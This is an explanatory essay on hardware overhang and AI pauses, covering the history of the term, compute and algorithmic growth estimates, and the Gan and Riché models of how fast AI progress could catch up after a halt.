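# Hardware Overhang and the Use of Time Bought by an AI Slowdown

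## What is a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is computing capacity that developers have not yet used to make AI more capable but could use quickly once some obstacle is gone. The term comes from early writing about how advanced AI might arrive, and the idea is now a standard argument against slowing AI down. Critics of a pause in training the most capable systems say that chips and methods would keep improving during it, so capabilities would leap when it ended. Supporters answer that the pause would give safety research time to catch up.

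### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. Building one takes compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI systems, which in practice means data centres full of specialised chips. It also takes algorithms (the design of the model and the procedure for training it), data for the model to learn from, and researchers, who need compute of their own to try out ideas. Training a model takes vastly more compute than using it to answer one question, so a company that can train a model can usually run a great many copies of it on the same machines.

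Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute through better methods and data. Its gains multiply with gains from hardware. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. One planning benchmark is weak evidence about AI, but the two kinds of gain multiply in AI too, so effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year.

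A bakery can illustrate the other terms, with ovens standing for compute and recipes for algorithms. Suppose the town council forbids a baker to sell more bread per day than he does now, for one year. This corresponds to a pause, which is a halt to training more capable models for some period. (If the council let sales grow, but more slowly, that would be a slowdown, or "pacing".) The baker starts the year with ten ovens. His supplier keeps delivering, so he ends it with twenty, and by experimenting with small batches he has found a recipe that doubles what each oven yields. He now has the capacity of forty ovens using the old recipe, but he sells as much bread as he did a year ago. The ten extra ovens are the hardware overhang, and the new recipe makes them more productive. When the order lapses, his sales can rise faster than they ever did. In AI, this is called catch-up growth, which means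 progress after a halt that is faster than the earlier trend and closes some or all of the gap to it. The size of the overhang depends heavily on whether a real supplier would keep delivering ovens that the baker isn't allowed to use.

In the bakery, an oven of a given size may start a fire in any month it is used, and lighting a bigger oven for the first time carries a separate risk. For AI, the state hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability, and the step hazard is the danger of each advance to a more capable one. Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger from later models, as work on the sprinklers might lower the danger from next year's oven. A lead is how much time the most advanced developer or country has over its closest rival, which in this analogy is the bakery across the street.

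Only the takeoff period has no counterpart in the oven analogy, because ovens don't design better ovens. This period runs from the point when AI automates AI research engineering to the point when it surpasses top human experts. Earlier writers used "takeoff" more loosely, for the progress from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, that progress takes a long time.

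### The older sense: the software arrives late

The LessWrong entry existed by October 2012 and cites a chapter that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published that year. Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the idea again with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). In their scenario, computing power keeps doubling as it has for decades, but the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, cheap computing power is widespread. People, or the AIs themselves, could then make copies across all that hardware until the AIs outnumbered humans, and the copies might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain.

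AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is developed. AI Impacts, a project that researches the likely course of AI, also describes the opposite case. If the software is developed while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be very expensive to run and will stay rare for a while.

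In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom put hardware into a general account of takeoff speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, gives his equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance might be low for hardware, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude simply by buying more of it. This was one of several reasons Bostrom thought a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months to years) was more likely than a slow one (decades).

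Readers objected almost at once. One participant in the reading group asked why a project that had reached human-level AI would not already be using plenty of hardware, if hardware is cheap and helpful. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the same objection, arguing that an AI that showed promise would already be running near the limit of the hardware its makers could plausibly get, and that Bostrom's scenario requires researchers who are content to pass up easy gains.

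This is a good objection, with the exception that people sometimes buy hardware for one purpose and later find another. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because homes and offices already had computers, and many had modems, which they had bought for other reasons. AI data centres in 2026 differ because companies build them for AI. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) use so much computing that the industry needs everything now under construction. If he is right, there is little idle hardware for a clever program to use.

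### The pause sense: a rule holds training back

The objection assumes that developers are free to use the compute they can get. A pause removes that freedom, so the idea came back in another form, with a law or agreement as the obstacle instead of a missing insight. While developers cannot train beyond some level, new chips keep arriving and researchers keep finding better methods, so the gap between what companies train and what they could train widens. When the restriction ends, they can close that gap in one or two very large training runs.

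During a pause, companies would presumably use their chips to serve customers. Those chips would still count towards the overhang if their owners could quickly switch them to training.

The two senses describe different shocks. In the older one, the world suddenly gets a huge number of copies of a new kind of system, while after a pause it gets a model several steps stronger than the last one anyone had the chance to study. The older overhang also depends on when a discovery happens, which nobody can predict, whereas one could at least try to estimate the overhang from a two-year pause.

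People often mix up these senses of the term. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post on LessWrong, reports that researchers use several definitions. When its author asked friends for theirs, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train such a system. A claim about sufficient hardware therefore means nothing unless it specifies how good the methods are. The post recommends avoiding the term, but its best candidate for a standard definition is that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. This is close to the pause sense. It also shifts attention from the world's total supply of chips to how much hardware a single developer uses and how much it could use.

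A commenter there proposed distinguishing between overhangs before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. A pre-AGI overhang exists if somebody could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before developers have scaled training as far as they can. A post-AGI overhang is how much more intelligence the first AGI could get out of the same compute by finding better algorithms.

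### Altman's case for starting early

The best-known use of the idea to argue against delay comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) wrote that AGI could come soon or late, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. He and many of his colleagues thought the safest of the four combinations was soon and slow. A slow takeoff leaves more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and for society to adapt. It also seemed to him that short timelines make coordination easier, and that they make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

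A late AGI with a slow takeoff seems even better than an early one, because the world would also get more years before the takeoff. Altman's argument therefore works only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Time during the takeoff must also be worth more than time before it, since he would give up some of the latter to get more of the former. His essay offers some support for this second premise, in the remark that OpenAI had done its best safety work with its most capable models.

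Readers disagreed about what Sam Altman meant by the overhang. In the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader pointed out that developers in 2023 still had plenty of room to increase their compute. If AGI came soon, it would arrive before they had used that room, so short timelines would mean a large overhang. Another reader thought Altman was imagining a delay of, say, ten years in working on AGI, after which computers would be so much better that a small cluster or even a laptop might run one. The first reader replied that "AGI in ten years" could then mean two different things. Researchers may work on the problem continuously and need ten years, or they may stop for ten years and then build AGI almost immediately. He added that Altman's claim follows easily under a third, post-AGI reading.

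The distinction between the two histories seems to me<br>

the most useful thing in the exchange. A long timeline does not create an overhang if developers use their chips the whole way through. A halt does. Altman's argument therefore has some force against a pause, and very little against AI that simply turns out to be hard to build.

Some readers doubted that Altman believed his own argument. They said someone worried about surplus compute would be unlikely to raise money to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* makes this case, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Altman's argument could still be sound even if his conduct is inconsistent with it.

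### Thompson's overhangs

In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson uses "overhangs" to mean problems that pile up for AI companies because their models improve so quickly. Slowing the improvement would reduce these overhangs, whereas in Altman's argument a delay increases the overhang. The first on Thompson's list is a "capability overhang", which he discusses alongside the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out work. He had argued earlier that changes to the harness did more than the release of the model itself to make Anthropic's Opus 4.5 dramatically more useful. Thompson accepts that the companies' concern about safety is sincere, but argues that slower progress at the frontier would also suit them commercially. From here on, "overhang" means surplus compute.

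### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, which, in a phrase quoted by Fortune (2026), the world currently "lacks". It did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no single company could risk slowing down alone. The government had already held up some releases, though not training. Fortune reports that export controls took Anthropic's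 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for an extra year or two, and state lawmakers, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a pacing framework.

### What a pause might restrict

"Pause" can refer to several policies, which allow different activities to continue. Under a total halt, nobody trains a more capable model. The closest thing to a popular demand for this is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. The letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and more than 50,000 people had signed it when *AISN 65*, an AI safety newsletter, covered it. Chip factories and small-scale research could continue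 even under a total halt on training, unless the rules covered them too.

A cap on training compute sets a maximum size for any one training run. Models can still improve under the cap as methods get better, so developers use algorithmic gains as they make them, but they accumulate chips that they may not combine into a larger run. A softer version limits how fast the maximum may grow. Altman favoured short timelines in his 2023 essay, but he also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important.

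The remaining option is to limit the share of compute that a company uses for capability research, which is work to make models more capable. Under a 20 per cent limit, a company with 100 units of compute may use 20 for capability research and the other 80 for serving customers, safety work or anything else. If its compute doubles to 200 units, it may use 40 for capability research and 160 for other work. Progress continues more slowly under such a limit, and researchers keep gaining experience with stronger models. But the company could move many of the 160 units to capability research soon after the limit lapsed.

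Evaluating any of these policies requires knowing how much of the lost progress developers would make up after the restriction ended, how quickly, and whether catching up would be more dangerous than uninterrupted progress. It also requires knowing what safety researchers would have to produce in the extra time to justify the restriction, and whether earlier delays, in AI and elsewhere, produced anything similar.

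## How fast would AI catch up after a pause?

How fast developers would catch up depends on how much compute accumulates during the pause and how long they need to turn it into better models. The amount of compute is fairly easy to estimate because researchers have measured most of the growth rates, but the time needed to use it is much harder to estimate, and the best available model relies on guesses.

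### What makes training compute grow

The usual source for these growth rates is Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI chips, models and data centres. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

Growth in training compute can be split into growth in spending and growth in the compute that each dollar buys (price-performance). On Epoch's figures, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and price-performance rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured fivefold growth, and spending accounts for about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Estimates of spending growth vary with the period, though. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts it at 2.4-fold a year since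 2016, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

Performance per dollar improves unevenly. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the rate of improvement is 36 to 66 per cent a year. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The improvement during a one-year pause would therefore depend partly on whether a new generation of chips arrived in that year.

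The other way is to measure the number of chips and the length of training runs. For frontier models released after 2018, Epoch AI found that the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the training run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips contributed about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, longer runs a third and faster chips the rest. Using more chips and running them for longer both cost money, so the extra spending accounts for those two shares.

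During a pause, chips would accumulate if companies kept buying them, and price-performance would improve if chipmakers kept designing new ones. Unspent money would also accumulate, but it could buy compute only if chips were available. The sensible length of a training run wouldn't increase, because pausing for two years doesn't make a two-year run more worthwhile.

Run length is also close to its limit. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would get better results. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 in Epoch's data. If it stopped growing, annual growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference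 with more chips.

The overhang depends more on the world's stock of chips than on the size of past training runs. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). Growth has slowed over that period. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow no faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown only 2.6-fold in a year. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025.

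### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain number in the calculation, and it affects the result the most. In most estimates, researchers pick a level of capability and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it fell across successive models that did so. They seldom have more than a handful of models for any one level, and companies often don't publish how much compute they used.

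Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collected the published estimates and found error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and he jokes that it may depend on what he had for breakfast. Other figures fall on both sides:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only about 1.6-fold a year when he holds data and model size fixed.
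- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that cluster around three- to fourfold, while questioning what they measure.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at 16- to 60-fold for matching a capability that some earlier model already had.

MIRI's range is a poor guide to progress after a pause. A developer who resumes wants to go beyond the old frontier, which is harder than reaching a known capability level with fewer resources.

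Some of the measured progress may also come from scaling. A much-cited estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues re-ran key innovations from those years in small experiments and surveyed the literature for others, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Much of the rest came from a few innovations that help more as runs get larger. In an example Ho takes from their work, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) is 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

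Training runs don't get larger during a pause, so some of this progress would stop showing up. The part that comes from methods researchers already have would return with the first larger run.

### The overhang after a two-year halt

Suppose that developers stop training more capable models for exactly two years and that every other growth rate stays the same. Holding those rates constant favors the overhang argument, because a halt would probably make companies order fewer chips. Without the halt, training compute would have grown 25-fold. The table uses the rates above to compare what a developer could use when the halt ends with what it could use when the halt began. For algorithms, it includes both Ho's tenfold estimate and the more cautious threefold estimate (interval 2 to 6) from Epoch's study of run length.

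| What improves during the halt | Growth per year | Gain after two years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance only, on a fixed budget | 1.49× | 2.2× | 1.8–2.8× |
| Installed compute | 3.3× | 11× | 7–17× |
| Installed compute, plus algorithms at 3× a year | 9.9× | 98× | 44–390× |
| Installed compute, plus algorithms at 10× a year | 33× | 1,100× | 44–27,000× |

The ranges in the last two rows reflect only uncertainty about algorithms. Installed compute already includes the effect of better chips, so price-performance is not counted again.

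If only price-performance improves during the halt, developers could afterward increase training compute by about six months' worth of normal growth. If companies keep installing chips at the rate seen since 2022, and each developer keeps its share of them, the increase is nearly 18 months' worth. At the slower 2.5-fold rate, the increase would be about sixfold, or 14 months' worth.

A 98-fold or 1,100-fold gain after the halt is smaller than the gain from two uninterrupted years, which would be 225-fold or 2,500-fold on the same assumptions. In both cases, the developer resumes with 2.3 times less effective compute than it would have had, because the algorithmic gains are the same with or without the halt. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, effective compute ordinarily grows by a factor of 2.3 in less than four months. So if developers could use everything they had accumulated at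 once, the lasting setback from a 24-month halt would be about four months. It would be even smaller if run length had already hit its limit, so that training compute would have grown only 3.6-fold a year without the halt.

A model with 98 times the effective compute is not 98 times as capable. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while compute multiplied. If 14 points correspond to a normal year of 15-fold growth in effective compute, a 98-fold gain corresponds to about 24 points, compared with 28 for two uninterrupted years. This conversion is rough, and Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

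The speed of catch-up also depends on the type of pause. If the pause capped the size of training runs, developers would already be using the better algorithms when it ended, so only the 11-fold gain in hardware would be left to exploit.

### Why the compute doesn't become capability at once

A training run takes months. If a developer chose the longest sensible run, its first stronger model would appear most of a year after the restriction ended. An overhang would let the developer finish sooner by spreading a shorter run over more chips, but the developer would then have to make a run of unfamiliar size work on the first attempt.

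The chips also have to be in the right place. A training run needs fast connections between its chips, whereas many separate data centres can share the work of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A company that stopped building during the pause could begin those two years of work only when the pause ended. If construction continued, large sites would already be ready. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

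Chips rarely reach their rated speed. Epoch AI's price-performance figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, but actual speed depends on software, memory and networking. Engineers also need time to learn new hardware. Epoch found that new numeric formats, the ways chips represent numbers, took three to four years to come into wide use.

Most importantly, much of the work of making a better model happens before the final training run. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that companies spend a minority of their research and development compute budgets on final training runs. The rest goes on things like experiments. With ten times the compute, researchers can run ten times as many experiments at once, but they often need the result of one before they can design the next. In a report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell makes the related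 argument that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may be limited by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results.

This is why research has diminishing returns to compute. It also shows a weakness in the table, which treats compute as if it directly determined capability. To the extent that compute speeds up research instead, an overhang helps developers progress faster but doesn't let them catch up immediately.

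### Gan's model of catch-up

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what follows if compute only buys speed. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single laboratory during the takeoff period. He takes the start and end points of that period from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI and whose name for the starting point is the "Automated Coder". The model has two equations for capability:

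$$K(t) = K_0 e^{Gt}, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $t$ is time in months since the Automated Coder.
- $K(t)$ is the laboratory's compute at time $t$, $K_0$ is its compute at the start, and $G$ is the monthly growth rate.
- $F$ is capability, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end point.
- $x$ is the share of compute that goes to capability research, so $xK$ is the research compute.
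- $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of research speed with respect to research compute. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$, four times the compute makes research twice as fast.
- $\phi(F)$ is how productive research is when a model of capability $F$ helps with it. It rises with $F$, because better models do research faster.

Now let the laboratory pause capability research at month $z$ for $\delta$ months, while its compute keeps growing. Write $x_0$ for its normal research share and $\gamma = \varepsilon G$ for the rate at which its research capacity grows. Moving everything that depends on capability to one side gives

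$$\frac{dF}{\phi(F)} = (x_0K_0)^{\varepsilon}\, e^{\gamma t}\, dt$$

The left side is the research that a small step in capability requires, and the right side is the research that the laboratory does in a short time. To get from the level at which it paused to some higher level $F$, it needs the same total amount of research whether or not it paused. Without the pause it does this research between month $z$ and month $t_0(F)$, the date on which it reaches $F$ at full speed. With the pause, it does it between month $z+\delta$ and a later date $t_p(F)$. Adding up the research over each period and setting the totals equal gives

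$$e^{\gamma t_0(F)} - e^{\gamma z} = e^{\gamma t_p(F)} - e^{\gamma(z+\delta)}$$

and therefore

$$e^{\gamma t_p(F)} = e^{\gamma t_0(F)} + e^{\gamma z}\left(e^{\gamma\delta} - 1\right)$$

The last term is the research capacity that the laboratory gave up by pausing.

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, so research capacity doubles every twelve months and $e^{\gamma t} = 2^{t/12}$. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. A 12-month pause at the very start gives up $2^1 - 1 = 1$ unit of capacity. Without the pause, the final milestone arrives when $2^{t/12}$ reaches $2^{1.5} = 2.83$. With the pause, it has to reach 3.83, which happens at month $12 \log_2 3.83 = 23.2$, so the pause delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months.

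Gan reports the 5.2 months in an appendix. The rest is arithmetic from his formula: the end moves from month 18 to about month 23, and the climb after the pause takes about 11 months instead of 18. (Gan writes that he used an AI model to derive and check his algebra and then checked it himself, so it is reassuring that the figure comes out the same by hand.)

The laboratory can make up so much of the lost time because it skipped the year in which it had the least compute. By months 18 to 23 it has enough compute to do those twelve months of research in about five. When it resumes, it progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without the pause, and by the end it is still about 35 per cent faster. It would cover the upper half of the capability scale in roughly 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

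In this model, a pause always gives up some capacity, so every later milestone arrives later than it would have without the pause, even though the gap keeps shrinking. Milestones just above the level where progress paused arrive almost a full year late, which matters if a rival is close behind.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Gan is explicit that his numbers are judgments and not estimates. The 18-month takeoff comes from the AI Futures Project. The doubling time for compute, the elasticity of one half and the tenfold rise in research productivity are illustrative values, as is the split of compute at full speed, with 50 per cent for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. He then sets the overall speed of research so that the takeoff period comes out at 18 months. (The model also has a safety side, which he calibrates to the AI Futures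 Project's 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, but this affects the danger of catching up and not its speed.)

The rise in research productivity affects the delay at the end only by changing how long the takeoff period lasts, because it otherwise cancels out of the formula. The other inputs matter a good deal, as the variations in the table show. The table is again arithmetic, and each row keeps Gan's values except for the stated change.

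| Change to the scenario | Delay at the end (months) | Climb after the pause (months) | Climb without a pause (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 11.2 | 18 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 6.7 | 12.7 | 18 |
| Research speed is proportional to compute ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 2.8 | 8.8 | 18 |
| Compute stands still during the pause | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Pause starts at month 12 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 6 |
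| Pause lasts 24 months | 12.5 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Takeoff takes 9 months | 8.1 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Takeoff takes 36 months | 2.0 | 26.0 | 36 |

Slower growth in compute changes the result only modestly, but if the laboratory's compute does not grow during the pause, there is no catch-up. The length of the takeoff period is also very uncertain. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts have medians between 9 and 18 months, but also leave a one-in-ten chance that the takeoff lasts longer than 3.6 years in the shortest forecast, or 15.5 years in the longest.

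The elasticity is harder to estimate because it is a single exponent that crudely summarizes everything that keeps extra compute from speeding up research. If experiments have to happen one after another, research may have a maximum speed however much compute is available, and the catch-up would then be slower than in any row with growing compute.

Two omissions in Gan's model have opposite effects on how quickly the laboratory catches up. In the model, nobody does capability research during the pause, so the laboratory returns with more chips but no new methods. If researchers kept finding better methods through small experiments, the laboratory could jump ahead as soon as it was allowed to use them. The model also leaves out training runs, so capability starts rising the day the pause ends. In reality, the laboratory's capability would stay flat for some months until it released a model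 several steps stronger. The model's smooth climb is therefore a better guide to when developers would catch up than to how large each step would be.

### Overhangs that run out

An earlier model, Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023), treats surplus as something developers use up. It has three pools: money not yet invested in training, hardware efficiency gains not yet made, and software efficiency gains not yet made. Capability is the sum of what developers have drawn from the three, counted in orders of magnitude. An explosive takeoff begins when the sum crosses a fixed threshold, roughly when AI can automate 90 per cent of cognitive work. AI then does most of the research, and developers use up what remains as much as a hundred times faster.

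Because the threshold is fixed, each extra order of magnitude from investment means one less is needed from software or hardware, and that software or hardware progress is still available when the takeoff begins. In Riché's model, software progress is the most dangerous kind to leave unused, because there is more of it and developers can make it fastest. Bigger investments also speed it up. A company that spends 100 times more on training ends up with a computer that can run about ten times as many copies of the finished model, so spending 10,000 times more allows about 100 times as many copies. Riché assumes that 100 times as many AI researchers produce ten times as much research, so software research becomes ten times faster.

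To see how much this matters, Riché had investment use up its pool three times faster before the takeoff. The takeoff's maximum speed rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the extra AI researchers, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. These figures are absurd as forecasts, and Riché says they are illustrative, that he set some parameters arbitrarily, and that he spent only 33 hours on the post. He argues that pausing software research would have a similar effect to speeding up investment, because developers would reach the threshold with more software gains left to make.

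Gan and Riché agree that progress could be faster after a pause than without one, but they measure different things. Gan's formula gives dates, and nothing in his model gets used up. Riché considers only the takeoff's top speed, which can rise even if a pause delays its start.

Riché's conclusion also depends on what the pause stops. It applies to a halt in software research while companies keep building ever larger training runs, which is close to the reverse of most pause proposals. If a rule capped the size of runs and left research free, developers would have to rely more on software progress to reach the threshold. By Riché's own logic, fewer software improvements would then remain when the takeoff began, developers would have fewer AI researchers to find them, and the takeoff would be slower. Developers would still have all their room to increase spending, but they could use it only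 slowly, because Riché allows 15 months for building a new supercomputer.

One reader of the post objected to treating the pool of money as fixed. The reader argued that what matters is the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips, and that the supply of chips keeps growing. If so, the pool would keep refilling during a cap on training, provided that chipmakers kept expanding while their best customers were barred from larger training runs.

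## Would chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause?

Estimates of catch-up growth usually assume that developers keep acquiring chips while training is paused. In Gan's model, a laboratory doubles its compute every six months whether or not it is pausing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, uses the same doubling time. But companies buy chips and hire researchers because they expect to profit from better models. If a pause weakened that expectation, developers might resume training with little more compute than they had when they stopped, and in Gan's model they would then not catch up at all.

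### How much chip demand would disappear

A pause would remove only part of the demand for AI chips, because companies also need chips to serve customers. For example, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for customers, a split of about 60 to 40.

A ban on training stronger models might not affect most research compute, because final training runs use only a minority of it. Epoch AI estimates that the share was about 10 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, a figure cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate similar shares for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, using accounts the companies had to publish when they listed on the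 stock market.

If these figures were typical, a ban on final training runs would remove about 6 per cent of a leading developer's demand for compute, and a ban on all AI research would remove 60 per cent. Chipmakers would lose a smaller share of their sales, because the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute.

The owners of idle research chips would probably use them to serve customers or rent them out. (SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.) This would reduce orders for new chips. On the 2025 figures, Anthropic would have had 2.5 times as much capacity for customers if it had used all its research compute to serve them. If customer demand then grew fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic's compute spending is growing according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company could go about eight months without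 new chips. If demand grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's computing capacity, it could go almost a year. A total ban on research could therefore leave a large gap in chip orders even if customer demand kept growing quickly.

It is less clear that demand would keep growing without better models. The L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 above $11.5 billion, more than twice what the company expected for all of 2025. Some of that growth presumably came from new models, which a pause would stop. Each unit of compute also does more work than before. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. If work per unit of compute kept rising at that rate, demand for agents would have to grow more than about 1.8-fold a year to require more compute.

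### Would investors keep building?

Investors faced this question on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, an index of chipmakers' shares fell almost 6 per cent that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are major buyers of chips, rose 1 to 2 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the buyers would stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which let its cash flow surge.

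Shares in companies that supply the chipmakers fell further than Nvidia's. *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (Yicai 第一财经, 2026) reports falls of 3.36 per cent for Nvidia, 7.25 per cent for ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, and 12.58 per cent for the materials supplier Soitec. This pattern is consistent with investors fearing that fewer factories would be built or expanded. But oil prices and interest rates were rising at the same time, and Luria doubted that a real slowdown was under way. A modest fall may therefore reflect a small chance of a very large cut in orders.

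Other analysts expected spending to hold up. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the L.A. Times that a pause in developing new models would not slow growth much, since existing models would keep serving customers. Dan Ives, whom Roytburg also quotes, thought that companies behind the leaders would use the time to catch up. They could do so even under an industry-wide pause if the rules only banned training models better than the best existing one.

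Companies could afford to keep building with revenue from existing models, but Luria argues that they might not want to. Their choice would depend largely on how long they expected the pause to last. If everyone knew the end date, a company might keep building to have the most chips on that day. But new capacity would have to pay for itself by serving customers if nobody knew whether the pause would ever end.

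Even a sharp cut in orders would take time to affect the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and that building a data centre takes one to two years. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for equipment, and building a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five. During a one-year pause, many of the new chips would therefore come from factories and data centres that companies had already committed to. Lower investment would mainly slow the growth of the chip stock after the pause, but over a five-year pause it could greatly reduce the overhang.

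Epoch AI's analysis also gives a reason to expect investment to slow even without a pause. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, and would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning and deployment, so on Epoch's estimate a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. A pause could make investors more hesitant, because it would delay the products whose earnings they use to decide whether to continue.

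So far the evidence for this slowdown is mixed. The world's computing capacity has been growing more slowly, but OpenAI's compute spending has been growing faster. It grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and the company has since committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### What a chip shortage proves

In 2023, AI developers could not get all the chips they wanted, and both sides of the overhang debate cited the shortage as evidence. Opponents of the overhang argument said that manufacturers had been cautious about expanding even in a boom. Manufacturers would presumably be more cautious if their largest customers suddenly needed fewer chips, so a pause would not end with a large surplus.

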